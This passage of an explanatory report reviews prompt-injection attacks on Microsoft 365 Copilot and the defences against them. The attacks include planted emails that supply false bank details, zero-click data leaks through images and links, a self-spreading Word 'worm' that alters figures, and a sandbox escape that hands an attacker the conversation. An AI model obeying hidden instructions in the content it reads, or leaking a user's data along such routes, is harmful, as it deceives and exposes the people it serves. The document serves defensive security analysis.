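Microsoft developed spotlighting, which alters outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and adds a rule to the system prompt against obeying anything in the altered text. The defence is probabilistic because the model may not follow the rule. The software can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special symbol throughout it, or convert it into an encoding that doesn't resemble ordinary writing. The random marker would have hindered Sharbat's forged quotation, because an attacker can't predict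 a marker that changes each time.

Prompt Shields is also probabilistic. It is a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Microsoft keeps training it on known injection techniques, so new wordings can get past it until Microsoft updates it to catch them. To test such defences, Microsoft ran a public contest in which more than 800 people submitted over 370,000 attack prompts, and it released the data for other researchers.

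Microsoft assumes that some injections will get through, so its remaining measures limit the damage. Permissions and sensitivity labels restrict what Copilot can read, and a data loss prevention policy can stop it from summarising certain labelled files. After Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through images, which browsers load without a click, Microsoft deterministically blocked that route and others, such as certain untrusted links. Some actions also require the user's consent. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

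### The defences applied to the bank-details attack

Spotlighting and Prompt Shields would have had a fair chance of stopping the bank-details attack, because it depended on hidden instructions. Without those instructions, Copilot would have had to choose between the number in the planted email and the correct one.

That competition would not always favour the correct number. Sharbat's false news about Microsoft's chief executive worked without hidden instructions, so even a perfect detector of such instructions would not have stopped it.

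The deterministic measures do little against a false answer. Blocking exfiltration has no effect because the attacker isn't trying to get any data out. The employee already had permission to read both the planted email and the supplier's file. A policy that stopped Copilot from reading the supplier's file could even have helped the attacker by removing the real number that competed with the false one, though Copilot could then no longer have cited the genuine file.

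Requiring user consent doesn't help much either, because Copilot took no action that needed approval. The employee was already the last safeguard in this attack, and made the payment after Copilot's false answer misled them.

Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, and the article's two categories of impact are data exfiltration and unintended actions by the application. The attack, which puts a wrong account number in an otherwise ordinary answer, fits neither category very well, although it could cost a company more than many leaks would.

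### Leaks after 2024

In June 2025, the research team Aim Labs made public EchoLeak, another way to steal data from Copilot that began with an email. Ravia (2025) describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack was "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the message. The attacker could then obtain material that Copilot had gathered from the victim's files and mail, whereas Bargury's documented leak carried one bit and needed a click.

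Aim Labs had reported the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January, and Willison (2025) noted on 11 June that it had been fixed. In his short summary, Willison describes the data as leaving when someone clicks a link, but Ravia's team discovered the flaw and is the better authority on what exploiting it required.

On 3 December 2026 the same team, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, published a sequel, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which reports three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The malicious email sat unopened until the user made an ordinary request (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Private data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The team concluded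 that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026).

The image route is the most revealing of the three because Microsoft had described blocking it in July 2025. A deterministic block guarantees a result only for the cases it covers, and the software has to apply it everywhere. The other two routes show that each ability Microsoft adds to Copilot, such as saving a file or running code, may give an attacker a new way to send data out.

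SearchLeak, an attack published in June 2026 by the data security company Varonis, put its instructions for Copilot in a link to a genuine Microsoft address rather than in a planted email. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a single click by the victim could expose emails, calendar entries, company files and one-time sign-in codes. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft had patched it before Varonis published the details.

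Two of the three weaknesses behind SearchLeak were old-fashioned web bugs. Microsoft's software neutralised dangerous output only after the browser had started to display it. The list of approved sites also included Bing, which could be made to contact an outside server. Bargury's team had used Bing to leak one bit in 2024, and in 2026 an attacker could use it to leak the text of an email subject line.

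Varonis found a similar one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the company reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026. The fix took about eight months, compared with roughly five for EchoLeak.

### False content and a hijacked session

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, describes an attack that closely resembles Malka's false login page. The attacker sends an email with extra text that the recipient may not be able to see. When the recipient asks Copilot to summarise the email, the summary ends with a false security alert and a link. In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their content into the link, so a click would have sent that content to the attacker.

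Malka first had to get a site into Bing, but Permiso's attacker supplied the link, so this part of the attack had become easier.

Results depended on where the user asked Copilot, which few employees would expect. Outlook's "Summarize" button refused the crudest attempt but was less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The chat pane in Outlook was usually more cautious, and Copilot in Teams complied most readily.

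Permiso reported the problem on 23 January, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. The fix reached every affected product on 11 March, and Microsoft published CVE-2026-26133 the next day. Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the message became inside the assistant's own interface. Ahmeti's impression is plausible, but Permiso did not measure the effect with users.

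The later attack most similar to the false bank details demonstration came from Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist. He hid instructions in a Word document that made Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. If someone then used that file as a source for another document, the process could repeat. The victim only had to use Copilot on an infected document during normal work.

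Måløy reported this in March 2026 and went public on 28 July. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, writes that Microsoft had made two fixes by then and that neither closed the underlying flaw. Of the cases here, this is the only one in which the attack still worked after the fixes. It is also the only one in which no data has to leave the organisation, so Microsoft could not stop it by blocking the data's way out. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but the bank-details case would lead one to expect this result.

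At Black Hat 2026, Ori Lahav and Dan Avraham of the data security company Rubrik showed an attack called ChatMate, which also began with a malicious document. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Rubrik Zero Labs, 2026) describes how an unseen attacker gains a channel into the conversation when the user asks the assistant about the document. The attacker can then send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. Rubrik calls this remote prompt execution.

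The name resembles Bargury's "remote Copilot execution", but the attack went considerably further than his, in which the attacker had only one message, written in advance. ChatMate also involved code execution in the ordinary sense, because it broke out of the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code. Callahan (2026) reports in *Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class* that the attacker inherited the victim's identity and access to data. Microsoft paid a bounty of $48,000 and patched the flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in June 2026. The flaw was a conventional one in Microsoft's cloud software, so the patch closed this way out of the isolated environment but did not make Copilot better at telling instructions from data.

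These cases bear out Bargury's prediction that the problem would last. They don't test his claim that a new jailbreak would take minutes or hours to find, since none of the researchers timed that. They also don't show how often such attacks succeed, because most of the cases come from companies that sell security products, and companies rarely publish failed attempts.

### Permissions, screening and monitoring

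In August 2024, many companies preparing for Copilot were cleaning up their file permissions because they worried that employees would use it to find salary lists or other documents that somebody had shared too widely. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person access only to what their job requires.

Bargury thought this was worth doing but addressed an old problem, because ordinary enterprise search could find the same files. An attacker who controls Copilot through an email acts with the victim's access. Even with perfect permissions, a finance employee can read financial records, so an attacker who controls that employee's Copilot can have it read them too.

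Bargury proposed treating malicious content as "promptware", by analogy with malware. Companies scan incoming files for malware before employees can open them, and he wanted them to scan text in the same way before an assistant reads it. He told TechTarget that email has a spam folder for suspicious messages, while Copilot had no equivalent.

Bargury acknowledged a difficulty with the analogy. Antivirus programs that relied on lists of known malicious files failed to keep up with new ones, and a list of known jailbreaks would have the same problem. He therefore wanted security tools to monitor what Copilot did after reading a message, much as newer products monitor how a program behaves. A tool might detect that Copilot, when asked about a supplier, had relied on an outsider's email while citing a different file. That requires detailed records of each step, which is why he objected so strongly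 to the black box.

Others put more weight on limiting what AI systems can access and do. Richard Harang, a security architect at the chip company Nvidia, advised organisations at the same conference to map their trust boundaries and prioritise access controls. A trust boundary is a point where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. Rehberger recommends restricting what an assistant can do, and Microsoft's article lists permissions first among its measures for limiting damage.

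Bargury objected specifically to the idea that better file permissions would be enough, and the three email demonstrations support him on that. He also advised developers to avoid displaying links and images, to ask for consent before sensitive actions and to keep user identities out of plugins. He said that a stranger's email with hidden instructions should never enter Copilot's input, so he was asking for a trust boundary.

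| Measure | False bank details | False login page | Yes-or-no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Shields or screening of email | Less likely to work | Less likely to work | Less likely to work |
| Stricter file permissions | No effect | No effect | Fails if the user cannot open the earnings file |
| Web search switched off | No effect | Fails | Fails |
| User approval for each web search | No effect | User might notice | User might notice |
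| No outside messages in Copilot's input | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Monitoring of Copilot's behaviour | Possible warning before payment | Possible warning, perhaps too late | Possible warning, perhaps too late |

Only excluding outside messages stops all three, but it also reduces the assistant's usefulness the most, because much of an employee's useful email comes from customers and suppliers.

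A compromise would let Copilot read outside messages but restrict what it could do with them. Microsoft's researchers have worked on this through information-flow control, in which software records where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about where it may go. Under such a rule, Copilot could summarise a stranger's email, but the email could not trigger a search of the user's files. Ordinary software would enforce the rule, so it would hold even if the model tried to follow the hidden instructions. In its article, Microsoft describes its system, FIDES, as research for the next generation of defences and does not say that Copilot uses it.

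For the bank details, Copilot could use the same approach to warn that an answer was based on an outside email, or refuse to give an account number from one. The employee would still need to heed the warning.

Zenity also contributed to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue includes the bank-details demonstration as a case study and breaks it into techniques such as RAG poisoning and citation manipulation. The entry gives security teams common names for the steps and a list to test their own assistants against, though it does not itself stop attacks.

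A company could also have stopped the bank-details attack without changing Copilot. Finance departments already receive forged invoices and emails announcing new account numbers, and a standard precaution is to phone the supplier on a known number before paying. This check works just as well when Copilot gives the wrong account number, as long as employees don't skip it because they trust Copilot's answer.
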